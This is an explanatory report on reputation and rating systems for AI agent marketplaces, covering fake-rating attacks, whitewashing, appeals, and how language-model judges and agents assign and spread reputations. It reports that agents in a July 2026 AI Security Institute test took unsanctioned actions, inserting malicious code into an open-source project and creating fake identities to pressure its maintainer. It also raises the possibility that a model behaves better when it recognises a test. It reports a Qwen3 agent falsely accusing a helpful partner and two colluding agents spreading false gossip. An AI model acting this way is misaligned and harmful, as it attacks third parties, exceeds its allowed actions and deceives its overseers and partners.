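Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 makes such attacks only slightly harder, and ruining a good reputation can cost less than improving a mediocre one. If an agent has 20 ratings with an average of 95, two zeros bring the average below 90. Raising the average of an agent with 20 ratings from 85 to 90 takes ten perfect scores. On Base, the two zeros would cost about half a cent and the ten perfect scores about 3 cents.

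Many agents have so few ratings that a single false one would distort their score. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no client feedback by 9 June 2026, and that 89% of the rest had feedback from only one client.

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are live.
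- Give each tag a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the mean with a median or trimmed mean, and cap each rater's influence.
- Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least count ratings with and without evidence separately.
- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that a rater forfeits after a successful dispute.
- Group wallets that appear to have the same owner, and cap each group's influence.

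These changes would stop many attacks that are easy to mount. They would do less to protect a supplier from a false complaint by a genuine customer, since only the deposit proposal involves a dispute over whether the rating was true.

### When somebody pays for the mistake

The models in earlier sections mostly treat wrong labels as independent accidents. The rule that excuses one bad act in two works because an honest agent rarely gets two bad ratings by chance, but a rival that writes both ratings can make them both bad every time. A limit of three failures in the last 20 jobs is no safer. If the marketplace takes failure reports from a registry like the one on Base, a rival can get a chosen competitor excluded by filing four false complaints, for about one cent in total.

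More ratings don't help much if they come from the same source. Xiong and colleagues traced the wallet that first funded each rater, and flagged groups with a common funder as possible coordinated campaigns. These groups included 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A common funder doesn't prove coordination, because a currency exchange can fund many unrelated wallets. But some patterns are hard to explain without coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 raters with one funder posted 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, and 73% of these ratings were exactly 70.

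Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The low flagged ratings may come from careless automation rather than malice. On Ethereum, the campaigns seem to have targeted agents that buyers were likely to choose, since flagged ratings affected 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, compared with 26% of rated agents overall.

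Longer-lasting labels also make false complaints more profitable. In the model, an agent with a bad label misses help worth about 32 if the recovery probability is 0.1, and about 316 if it is 0.01. A rival that picks up a tenth of this business gains about 3 in the first case and 32 in the second. If attackers respond by filing more false complaints, they can raise the error rate above the one the marketplace assumed when it chose how long labels last.

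Easier forgiveness limits this damage but also helps real cheats. If a registry clears a bad label after ten unverified good ratings, a cheat can buy all ten on Base for under 3 cents. An innocent supplier can do the same to get rid of a false complaint, so honest agents also have a reason to buy fake ratings.

### Retaliation on eBay

Genuine customers may also misreport, or say nothing, because they fear a bad rating in return. On eBay, buyers and sellers originally rated each other. Sellers could wait to see the buyer's rating before leaving their own, so a buyer who complained risked a negative rating. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings.

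One-way rating prevents this kind of retaliation, but it also stops sellers from using ratings to warn one another about buyers who make false complaints. A dishonest buyer therefore risks less by threatening a seller with a bad rating to get a refund. A marketplace could instead let both sides rate and publish the ratings together, so that neither sees the other's rating before writing its own.

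Under ERC-8004, a buyer doesn't need a registered identity, and without one it can't receive a rating, so a seller can't retaliate by rating it badly. An agent that both buys and sells is more exposed to retaliation. The draft standard recommended that such an agent post its ratings from its registered wallet. This makes the ratings easier to assess, but it also shows the seller whom to retaliate against. OB-David found that agents rarely rated one another, so it is too early to tell how common retaliation will be.

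### Four ways to deal with false ratings

| Method | False ratings it can remove | New mistakes it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Complaints that the agent can disprove | Guilty agents win, or innocent ones can't prove their case |
| Evidence requirements | Ratings from wallets with no record of a transaction | Customers without proof can't report a real failure |
| Rater weighting | Repeated or coordinated ratings | True complaints from new or isolated customers count for little |
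| Rating deposits | Attacks that are worth less than the deposit | Honest customers stay silent to avoid the risk |

One proposal in the ERC-8004 discussion would let an agent challenge a rating by putting up a bond, which would start a community review. Because only the rater can revoke a rating, scoring services would have to agree to follow the review's outcome.

An appeals process is useful only if it distinguishes innocent agents from guilty ones. The table shows the slow-recovery model with appeals added, an assessment error rate of 5% and a recovery probability of 0.1. An agent in good standing can appeal before a bad judgement changes its label.

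| False judgements overturned | Correct judgements overturned | Honest agents with good labels | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 66% | 9.5*b* |
| 80% | 0% | 90% | 9.9*b* |
| 80% | 40% | 90% | 5.9*b* |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 1.9*b* |

Unlike easier forgiveness, an accurate appeal protects honest agents without weakening deterrence. In this model, an appeal that overturns 80% of all bad judgements, true or false, has exactly the same effect as clearing bad labels five times as fast. With *b* = 3, the marketplace can deter a supplier from keeping a prepayment of 20 only if appeals clear fewer than about a third of guilty agents.

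The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of an appeal body. When cheating is much rarer than error, most negative ratings are false, so a body that granted every appeal would usually be right, but it would also clear every cheat who appealed.

Requiring a bond that an agent forfeits if it loses its appeal can discourage guilty agents from appealing. Suppose innocent agents win 80% of appeals, guilty ones win 30%, and a good label is worth 32. Any bond between about 14 and 128 then makes an appeal worthwhile for an innocent agent but not for a guilty one. However, an innocent newcomer may not have 14 to put up, and no bond can deter only the guilty if both groups are equally likely to win.

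An optional proof of payment does little to prevent abuse. On Base, flagged raters wrote 92.6% of ratings with a claimed payment proof and the same share of ratings without any evidence. For the proof to help, the registry would have to verify each payment itself.

Verifying that a rater paid the agent takes more than matching the payment to the agent's wallet. Of 669 ratings on Base that identified an x402 payment, 668 pointed to payments into a single shared escrow account, which later pays the provider, so a simple wallet check would reject nearly all of them.

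A verified payment doesn't prove that a rating is honest. A rival can buy a job for a cent and then lie about the result, and a dishonest agent can pay itself from another wallet and praise its own work. Records of the work provide better evidence. In a job standard published by Ethereum, a client's payment stays in escrow until an evaluator confirms or rejects the work. However, the client can act as the evaluator, and its verdict is then no more independent than an ordinary rating.

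On Base, one rater rated the same agent 1,181 times, so capping each rater's influence is an obvious improvement. Removing all flagged ratings is more drastic. It would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no ratings, and some of the removed ratings may have been genuine.

A median limits the effect of a few extreme ratings, but it treats true complaints the same way as false ones. An agent that cheats four of every ten customers and earns a perfect 100 from the other six has a median rating of 100. The marketplace should therefore also show the share of customers with verified complaints.

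**Rating deposits.** Suppose an appeal body upholds 20% of false complaints and rejects 20% of true ones, and a rival gains 32 if its false complaint is upheld. Making complainants pay a deposit of about 8, which they forfeit if their complaint is rejected, makes the attack unprofitable. But an honest customer then loses about 1.6 on average by complaining. To offset that loss, the customer needs a reward of just over 2 when a complaint is upheld, and the deposit has to rise slightly so that the reward doesn't make false complaints profitable.

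AgentValve, a proposed system, limits the damage from malicious ratings without judging whether ratings are true, but it doesn't repair that damage. Agents extend one another limited amounts of trust, measured in money, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust can cover it. A bad rating permanently uses up the trust along the chain. A malicious buyer has to earn honest agents' trust by paying honest sellers, and its bad ratings use up the trust it earned. If chains have at most four links, a buyer that has paid honest sellers $10 can destroy at most $30 of the trust among honest agents.

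### Undoing the consequences

After a successful appeal, the marketplace must also revisit the labels that depended on the false one. Under stern judging, the glossary seller got a bad label for helping the supplier, and that label is now wrong too. An agent that refused the supplier while the supplier was labelled bad followed the rules and should keep its good label. To tell these cases apart, the marketplace must store the label that each judgement relied on.

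## Escaping a bad label by changing identity

A supplier that loses an appeal against a bad label can still escape the label by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. This is unusually easy for software, because the owner only needs to open a new account, which takes a few seconds.

### Why honest newcomers pay for free names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) models how cooperation is affected when agents can change their names freely. Agents from a large population meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, it gains 2 and the other loses 1. Some agents leave each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but an agent can take a new name at any time.

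If agents cannot change their names, a mild penalty is enough to get nearly everybody to cooperate. Agents defect for one period against anyone who has just broken the norm. But a cheat that can freely change its name avoids this penalty by returning as a newcomer, so agents have to treat newcomers worse than established agents.

In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established agents, which defect against them some of the time. If agents stay for ten periods on average, the established agent defects in about 58% of these meetings. The dues are then just high enough to cancel the extra payoff of 1 that an agent gets by cheating and starting again under a new identity.

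A genuine newcomer faces the same dues although it has cheated nobody. Once established, it recovers part of them by collecting dues from others, but it still ends up about half a unit worse off than under full cooperation. This loss is a larger share of its total payoff in markets where agents leave sooner: 0.5% if they stay for 100 periods on average, 5% if they stay for ten and 11% if they stay for five.

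Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where a few acts go wrong, no equilibrium does much better than one in which established agents exploit newcomers. An established agent has to expect a higher payoff than a newcomer, or it would cheat and start again under a new identity. Exploiting newcomers creates this gap with the least waste. Compared with mutual cooperation, the newcomer loses 2 and the established agent gains 1, so only 1 is wasted, whereas mutual defection wastes 2.

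Mistreating newcomers only after a period in which somebody defected would spare few of them in a large market, because mistakes also look like defections. With 1,000 agents and a 1% error rate, only about one period in 23,000 would pass without a mistake.

This argument also counts against starting newcomers on small jobs. The value lost by keeping jobs small goes to nobody, while the value a newcomer gives up by working at a discount goes to its customers. However, every meeting in the model has the same stakes, so the model leaves out the main advantage of small jobs, that a cheat can't take much.

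### The most a bad label can take away

If an agent can re-register under a new identity, a bad label never costs it more than the price of that identity plus the business it loses as a newcomer.

The table applies this cap to the earlier model of slow recovery, with *b* = 3, 5% assessment errors and every act checked. It assumes that starting again reduces an agent's payoff by 12.

| Verified good acts needed to clear the label | Loss for an agent that keeps its name | Loss for an agent that can re-register |
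|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 12 |
| 10 | 32 | 12 |
| 100 | 316 | 12 |

Once a bad label takes about four good acts to clear, making it last longer does not increase the penalty for an agent that can re-register. It greatly increases the penalty for an agent that can't, such as a supplier whose contracts or professional licence are in its old name. It also hurts owners who could re-register but think doing so is dishonest.

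Long-lasting labels become less informative for the same reason. Suppose 100 agents have bad labels and half of them are cheats. If 90% of the cheats change their names but only 20% of the honest agents do, 40 honest agents and five cheats still have the label. A buyer that refuses them all turns away eight honest agents for every cheat, while the 45 cheats that changed their names are among the newcomers.

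A marketplace can raise the cap by making it more expensive to start again, but this also raises the cost for honest newcomers. With 5% assessment errors, the restart cost must be about 22 to deter the translation supplier from keeping a prepayment of 20. An honest newcomer that gains 2 from each exchange needs about 11 exchanges to earn that back, and many agents may not expect to stay that long.

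An entry fee wastes less than mistreatment because somebody receives the money, but it can exclude poorer agents. In Friedman and Resnick's example, agents stay for ten periods on average, and a given sum matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy agents as to poor ones. The fee must be at least 111 to stop wealthy agents from cheating, but a poor agent can earn only about 10 during its stay.

Friedman and Resnick prefer pseudonyms that hide a participant's identity but can't be replaced. An issuer checks each participant's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person in each market. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the issuer certify the pseudonym without seeing it. Participants can still use other names, but everyone treats those names with suspicion. In an agent market, the issuer would have to limit names per owner, not per agent, because one owner can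 create any number of agents.

### When a good reputation becomes worth cashing in

Whether a cheat changes identity also depends on how much business its old name attracts. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent's rating and maturity determine demand, which is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent. Maturity is the amount of evidence behind the rating, so a perfect rating based on two jobs attracts little demand.

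In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee and choose how much effort to put into quality. More effort improves its future ratings. Or it can take much of the money customers have entrusted to it, pay the re-entry cost and start again with almost no reputation.

In the numerical example, an honest agent earns 6% of demand as a fee, while a cheat takes 70%. Re-entering under a new identity costs 5% of maximum demand, and the new identity attracts 1% of maximum demand. Each period's income counts for 90% as much as the previous period's. The table shows what each choice is worth, as a share of maximum demand, when reputations change very slowly. The deposit is a share of demand that the agent forfeits if it cheats, and locking it up costs 3% of the deposit per period.

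| Situation | Honest work | Cheating once and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of maximum demand, no deposit | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| Maximum demand, no deposit | 0.600 | 0.655 |
| Maximum demand, 10% deposit | 0.570 | 0.555 |

Without a deposit, cheating is more profitable than honesty once demand passes about 45% of its maximum. Each unit of demand is worth 0.6 in present and future fees to an honest agent and 0.7 to one that cheats. A better reputation brings more demand, so it raises the gain from cheating more than the reward for honesty. Buyers therefore cannot assume that the best-rated agents have the most to lose by cheating.

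The general condition compares the fee *f*, the share *θ* that a cheat can take, and the discount factor *β*, which is the weight of next period's income relative to this period's. With no deposit, a better reputation strengthens discipline if

*f* / (1 − *β*) > *θ*.

If *β* were 0.95 instead of 0.9, each unit of demand would be worth 1.2 in fees, and cheating would never be profitable in this example. If re-entry were free and *β* stayed at 0.9, cheating would be profitable at every level of demand.

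A deposit of about 8% is enough to remove the temptation to cheat, even at maximum demand. But Gatta and colleagues proved that a larger deposit doesn't make an agent that always works honestly put more effort into quality, and may make it put in less. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

A cheat may not need a new name if the only penalty is a bad rating, because it keeps its long history and most of its score. In simulations, cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations under this rule than when a cheat had to start again. Lowering a proven cheat's score may therefore punish it less than closing its account would.

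### Making it harder to start again

**Accountable owners.** The most direct defence is to tie each agent to a person or firm that would be hard to replace. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose computing an agent's identifier from its program, its user's verified identity and its configuration, which includes digital fingerprints of the model's weights and the prompt. Every update adds a signed entry to a chain of versions, so an auditor can check which registered version did a job. In most of their prototype tests with small records, a proof took 39 to 52 seconds to produce and less than a tenth of a second to check.

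They also simulated attackers that earned a good reputation for writing code and then used it to sell bad security reviews, with help from fresh identities. These attacks succeeded 38% of the time when each agent had one overall score and 3% under the proposed system. Without forfeited deposits, the success rate under that system rose to 33%, so deposits accounted for most of the reduction. The system also had a false-positive rate of 55%, which would be especially harmful with verified owners, because an honest owner couldn't escape a false label by changing identity.

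**Deposits.** The same paper proposes letting well-rated agents post smaller deposits, as long as what they can forfeit covers the largest gain from a single attack. In the example from Gatta and colleagues, covering that gain takes a deposit of about 70% of demand instead of 8%. The 8% deposit works only if a cheating agent cares about the fees it would lose, so 70% is safer when an owner may be about to leave the market.

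A probation period that only requires waiting restrains software less than people, because an owner can register a thousand agents today, leave them idle and start using them in a month. A probation that requires paid work for established customers is harder to fake. People have long used similar rules. Friedman and Resnick mention that online traders of *Magic* cards expected the partner without an established reputation to send their card first.

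To rate a provider that a buyer hasn't used, *Anduin* searches the payment records for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one the buyer already uses. An attacker can have fake buyers pay its own fake provider as often as it likes and lose only the transaction fees. But to influence a real buyer's ratings, the fake buyers must also pay a provider that the real buyer already uses, and the attacker loses that money. Ramji and colleagues proved that the attacker can't raise its rating above the total it has spent this way, however many fake buyers it creates.

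They tested the method on 157 days of x402 payments worth $6.1 million. For each of 813 buyers, they checked whether each method's top-ranked provider was the new one the buyer paid next. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
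| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by buyers that share a provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers that share a provider | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| *Anduin*'s best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

*Anduin* predicted buyers' choices almost as well as the best simple method and made first place about 23 times as expensive to fake. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Attacking a single buyer is much cheaper. Reaching first place for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, cost $291, so an attacker that could steal more than $291 would still profit.

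These costs also assume that the attacker's provider has never served an honest buyer. A cheat that starts with some honest work earns genuine links and may need to buy fewer fake ones. The honest providers that the attacker pays also deliver services in return, which it may be able to use or resell.

A provider that changes its name loses its links, but an honest newcomer has none either and stays unrated until a suitable buyer tries it. If several agents share a wallet, the system mixes up their histories. Ramji and colleagues found that counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider predicted choices slightly better than counting dollars. But they couldn't put a dollar figure on faking this measure, because faking it also requires waiting.

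Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve system limits how much newcomers can take instead of how highly they rank. At any moment, the most that honest agents can lose to dishonest agents is the total trust, measured in money, that the honest agents have extended to them. In tests, adding 10,000 fake identities did not change this limit. Under two simpler policies based on marketwide ratings, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of identities.

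A new provider can pay a non-refundable fee to be trusted with a first payment of the same amount. If it pays a $5 fee, takes a $5 payment without doing the job and disappears, it gains nothing, even if it repeats this under new names.

However, the limit applies only at a single moment, so losses can still grow over time. A provider can earn more trust by doing honest work and then cheat on a larger scale. If buyers don't notice a failure before the feedback deadline, the trust behind the payment becomes available again and the provider can repeat the fraud. The limit also blocks honest trade where trust is scarce. On a network built from Ethereum transactions, the system could route only half of the test payments even under the loosest settings.

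### What a label should attach to

A human trader is usually one person with one history, but a software agent consists of parts that can change separately. The translation supplier is a running instance with its own account and memory. It runs on a version of a model that other agents may also use. A developer trained the model, and an operator wrote the supplier's instructions and collects its income. The table shows what happens to a bad label attached to each of these.

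| Label attached to | Operator copies the agent | Operator sells the identity | Operator changes the prompt | Operator installs a new model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The copy starts clean | The new owner gets the label | Label stays | Label stays |
| Model version | The copy has the label | Label stays | Label stays | The agent escapes the label |
| Developer | The copy has the label | Label stays | Label stays | Label stays unless the developer changes |
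| Operator | The copy has the label | The new owner's label applies | Label stays | Label stays |

Buyers use labels to predict how an agent will behave, which is a reason to attach them to the model version and the prompt, since these largely determine its behaviour. Labels also deter cheating, but only if the party that decides whether to cheat, usually the operator, loses business as a result.

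If copies of an agent start without a record, copying is another form of whitewashing. If they inherit the agent's record, the operator can use one good reputation many times over. For example, a supplier that customers trust with one prepayment of 20 can become a hundred suppliers that take 2,000 between them before the first complaint arrives. Attaching the label to the operator makes all the copies share the consequences, but the marketplace also has to limit the total prepayments they can hold.

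Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. In the example from Gatta and colleagues, with no deposit, an honest buyer would pay at most 0.60 for an identity with maximum demand. A buyer that planned to steal once and leave could pay up to 0.70, and so could outbid the honest one. Friedman and Resnick cite a model in which names pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, which makes a name less informative but not worthless. A marketplace could keep the old record visible, mark the date of sale and apply newcomer limits to the new owner.

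An operator can change a well-rated supplier's prompt to make it skip jobs, and none of the four labels will change until customers complain. The identifier proposed in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* would show that the prompt had changed, but not whether the change mattered. Correcting a typo would change the identifier, and so would adding an instruction to cheat. A new identifier is therefore a good reason to check the supplier's next few jobs, but not to erase or replace its label.

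**A new model version.** An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, raises the question of how much of an old label a new version should inherit. In July 2026 the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer, according to Dunton (2026) in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

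If a newer model from the same developer attacked less on the same challenge but said more often that it was in a test, giving it Mythos 5's full label would probably exaggerate the risk it poses. Giving it a clean record could understate that risk, because some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. A label on Mythos 5 itself would also need a qualification, because Dunton notes that the tested configuration was not commercially available.

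A marketplace could let a new version inherit part of the old record. Under the beta reputation system, a newcomer starts with a score of 0.5. Suppose an agent has 10 good and 30 bad ratings under this system and then changes its model.

| Share of the old record kept | Score after the update | Score after 10 verified good jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| One fifth | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.92 |

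Keeping a fifth of the record gives buyers an initial warning and lets a real improvement show quickly. But three trivial updates in a row would raise the score to 0.47 without a single good job, unless the marketplace waits for verified jobs before it discounts old complaints.

### How much an agent should inherit

If complaints carry over when an agent is copied, renamed or updated, its operator can't escape them by making those changes. This inheritance also puts the loss on the party that can prevent the next failure. If the label instead attaches only to a model that 1,000 operators share, a fraud that costs them 20 in total business costs the guilty operator only 0.02. Old results can also help buyers judge a new version, which may share its predecessor's training data, tools and faults.

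Operators have less reason to fix those faults if their agents inherit too many old complaints. An operator that replaces a bad model but keeps every complaint gains little business from the repair, and may find it cheaper to change its name. Labels on developers or models also punish operators that had nothing to do with the failure. A label on the operator avoids this, but it reveals which agents belong to the same firm. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar trade-off over how many markets one pseudonym should cover. If it covers more markets, cheats have fewer places to start afresh, but observers can connect activities that an honest participant wants to keep separate.

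A lasting label should probably be attached to the operator, with results listed separately for each model version and prompt. Buyers could then give less weight to failures by a version the operator no longer uses, and the operator would still lose business if its agents kept failing. But an operator can escape its label by setting up a new company. The label can therefore cost it no more than the price of the new company, any new deposits and the business it loses while it wins customers again.

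## How language-model and learning agents judge and forgive

The norms in earlier sections work only if judges apply them. In an agent market, many judges will be language models that read a delivery log and decide whether a supplier did its job. Unless an operator states a norm in the prompt, the model applies whatever rule it learned in training.

### The rules that models apply as judges

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In each prompt, they described one person who helped another or refused to, and asked the model to label that person good or bad. They also included the model's earlier opinion of the person who needed help. They varied the names, the wording and the kind of help, which produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four cases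 that define a second-order norm.

All but one of the models generally judged it good to help a partner with a good label and bad to refuse to help one. They disagreed about partners with a bad label.

| Models | Closest norm | Label for the glossary seller after it refuses a bad supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 21 | Between image scoring and simple standing | Good or bad, depending on the model |
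| Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B | Between image scoring and shunning | Usually bad |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Stern judging | Usually good |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 | None | No consistent rule |

Most models approved of helping a bad partner, so they differed mainly in how often they excused a refusal to help one. Excusing even a modest share of these refusals prevents much of the cascade of bad labels. When agents share labels and 5% of assessments are wrong, excusing 20% of justified refusals raises the share of good labels from 50% to 80%.

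In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring toward simple standing. But closely related models could follow very different norms, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. A marketplace that updates its judging model may therefore unintentionally change the norm it applies.

Wei and colleagues asked two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge acts in their three-agent game, with 50 runs for each case. They called the two actions X and Y so that the word "cooperate" couldn't influence the judgments. Both models' judgments were still close to image scoring.

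These prompts also gave the acting agent's own label, which Pires and colleagues left out. The models approved of contributing in almost every case, so an agent labelled bad could usually regain a good label with one contribution, which is a recovery probability near 1. Wei and colleagues call current models too forgiving because the models seldom approve of holding back when one member of the group is bad, not because of this easy recovery.

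### What their verdicts would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues put the extracted norms into a simulation of 100 agents with *b* = 5*c* and 1% errors in both action and assessment. Agents could help everybody, help nobody or discriminate, and tended to copy agents that earned more. All agents adopted the language model's verdicts.

With shared labels, donors helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, at about 50% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B did best because its norm was close to stern judging.

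With private labels, the same model produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, sustained moderate cooperation under both conditions. An operator therefore needs to know whether buyers will share a model's verdicts before choosing it as the judge.

Cooperation was low with GPT-4o even though its judgments roughly matched simple standing, a good norm. It treated bad partners much as that norm does, but it sometimes gave a good label to someone who had refused a good partner. Defectors could therefore keep good labels without helping anyone.

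### Instructions that backfire

One remedy is to tell the judge what its verdicts are for, which Pires and colleagues tried by adding one instruction at a time. When they told several models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved toward image scoring. That would help where labels are private, but where labels are shared it moves a model away from simple standing, which does better there.

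Other instructions affected models differently. Asking the judge to imagine itself in the donor's position moved Phi-4 toward simple standing, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B toward shunning. Asking what would happen if everyone judged the same way led Llama 3.1 8B to call every act bad, even helping a good partner.

Wei and colleagues had more success when they asked models for a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riding, and told them that defection can be acceptable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then approved more often of withholding help from bad agents, especially when both of the other agents were bad. When only one was bad, they excused a good agent for withholding help in only a minority of runs.

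The two studies used different models and games, so they are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that an operator should state the exception explicitly, as in "do not penalise a seller for refusing a badly rated customer". A general instruction such as "promote cooperation" gives a judge no reason to excuse the glossary seller.

### When all the judges run on one model

Many buyers will probably use the same few models. If one of these models misreads a delivery log, every buyer that relies on it may make the same mistake.

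Suppose three judges each get 5% of assessments wrong and a marketplace follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If half of each judge's mistakes affect all three judges at once, this rises to 2.7%. If all of their mistakes are shared, it's 5%, the same as for a single judge.

Looking at more of an agent's past acts has the same limitation. The rule that excuses one bad act in two rarely mislabels an honest agent if mistakes are independent. But if the model can't read the translation supplier's file format, every delivery will look like a failure, no matter how many the model checks.

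Pires and colleagues found evidence that such systematic mistakes are likely. Nearly all the models judged people differently depending on the gender and region their names suggested. The situation affected verdicts even more, and verdicts varied more when a prompt said only that someone needed help than when it said what the money was for. A supplier whose name or task description triggers a harsh verdict from one copy of a model will probably get the same verdict from the other copies.

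Shared mistakes slow the spread of disagreement. Under stern judging with private labels and independent 5% errors, agreement between two judges falls from 100% to 75% in about three rounds. If nine in ten mistakes are shared, the same drop takes about 34 rounds. Agreement still eventually falls to 50%, because the mistakes they don't share keep spreading. Two buyers that run the same model will usually make some separate mistakes, since they have different prompts and memories.

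None of these experiments measured how often judges built on the same model make the same mistake. The simulation by Pires and colleagues has all agents consult a single model but treats each agent's errors as independent, so it probably understates the harm from a shared bias.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested whether agents would give up some of their own payoff to help a stranger, which is harder than judging a described act. It used ALIGN, a system in which agents publish messages about how others have treated them. Nine agents played a donation game with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 for 36 rounds, and no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a public message about the donor. The prompts told every agent to care only about its own long-term payoff.

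The researchers ran the game five times with each of eight models. In the runs below, agents believed that the game would continue indefinitely.

| Model | Donors that helped, no gossip | Donors that helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
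| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip clearly helped, and the models trained for reasoning often responded to incentives as the theory predicts. When the agents knew that the game would end after 36 rounds, a good reputation had no value in the last round, so it had none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The four reasoning models then helped at most 2% of the time, even with gossip. GPT-4o mini still helped 96% of the time, which benefits its partners but makes it easy to exploit.

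The same researchers simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers who could post public reviews. Reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% among agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode, but only from 0% to 13% among agents running GPT-4o mini. So a model that helps almost everyone in the donation game may still sell poor goods.

**False gossip.** The experiment included two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the models, honest agents still earned more than the colluders on average. The honest agents compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted those that didn't match it. That defence may be weaker in a large market, where a buyer has little experience of the agents the messages describe.

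Some agents also lied without being told to. In one game, an agent running Qwen3-235B received help from a donor called Jack and then falsely announced that Jack had defected. It advised others to "withhold cooperation from Jack until he demonstrates a willingness to reciprocate", which gave Jack a way to clear his name.

Replacing the messages with a bare 1 or 0 greatly reduced cooperation when agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even when the prompt explained that 1 was positive, several models did worse than with full messages. A full message can include a reason as well as a verdict, so a later buyer can distinguish a refusal to help a cheat from an ordinary refusal.

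### Recorded reputations and broken links

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to written records than to gossip. In its system, RepuNet, each agent describes every partner in words and scores it from −1 to 1. Agents can pass on gossip and choose whom to stay connected to. The experiments used 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some instructed to value the common good and others to favour themselves. Ren and colleagues ran each of three games five times and removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

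| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no recorded reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The percentages are cooperation rates over the last five rounds. Most of the benefit came from keeping a record, and gossip added only a few percentage points. This is consistent with the ALIGN results, because RepuNet's agents could meet again and choose their partners, whereas ALIGN's agents never met the same partner twice and had to rely on what others told them.

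Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and dropped their links to agents with low scores. It is less clear how the dropped agents could return. Gossip can lead an agent to cut a link with another agent it has met, but the agent can build or rebuild a link only after a direct encounter. A single false story can therefore separate a supplier from a customer, and ten favourable stories can improve the supplier's score but can't restore the link.

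False accusations may have been rare in these games, since about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive. That protects honest agents but gives others little warning about cheats. The bias towards positive gossip may be specific to certain models. In the ALIGN donation games, reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while chat models mostly described the defection neutrally.

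### Reputation against repetition, mediation and contracts

Both of those studies compared having a reputation system with having none. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways to support cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points.

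The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One meeting, no support | 0.07 |
| Reputation: the partner's own recent games | 0.32 |
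| Reputation: also the games of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
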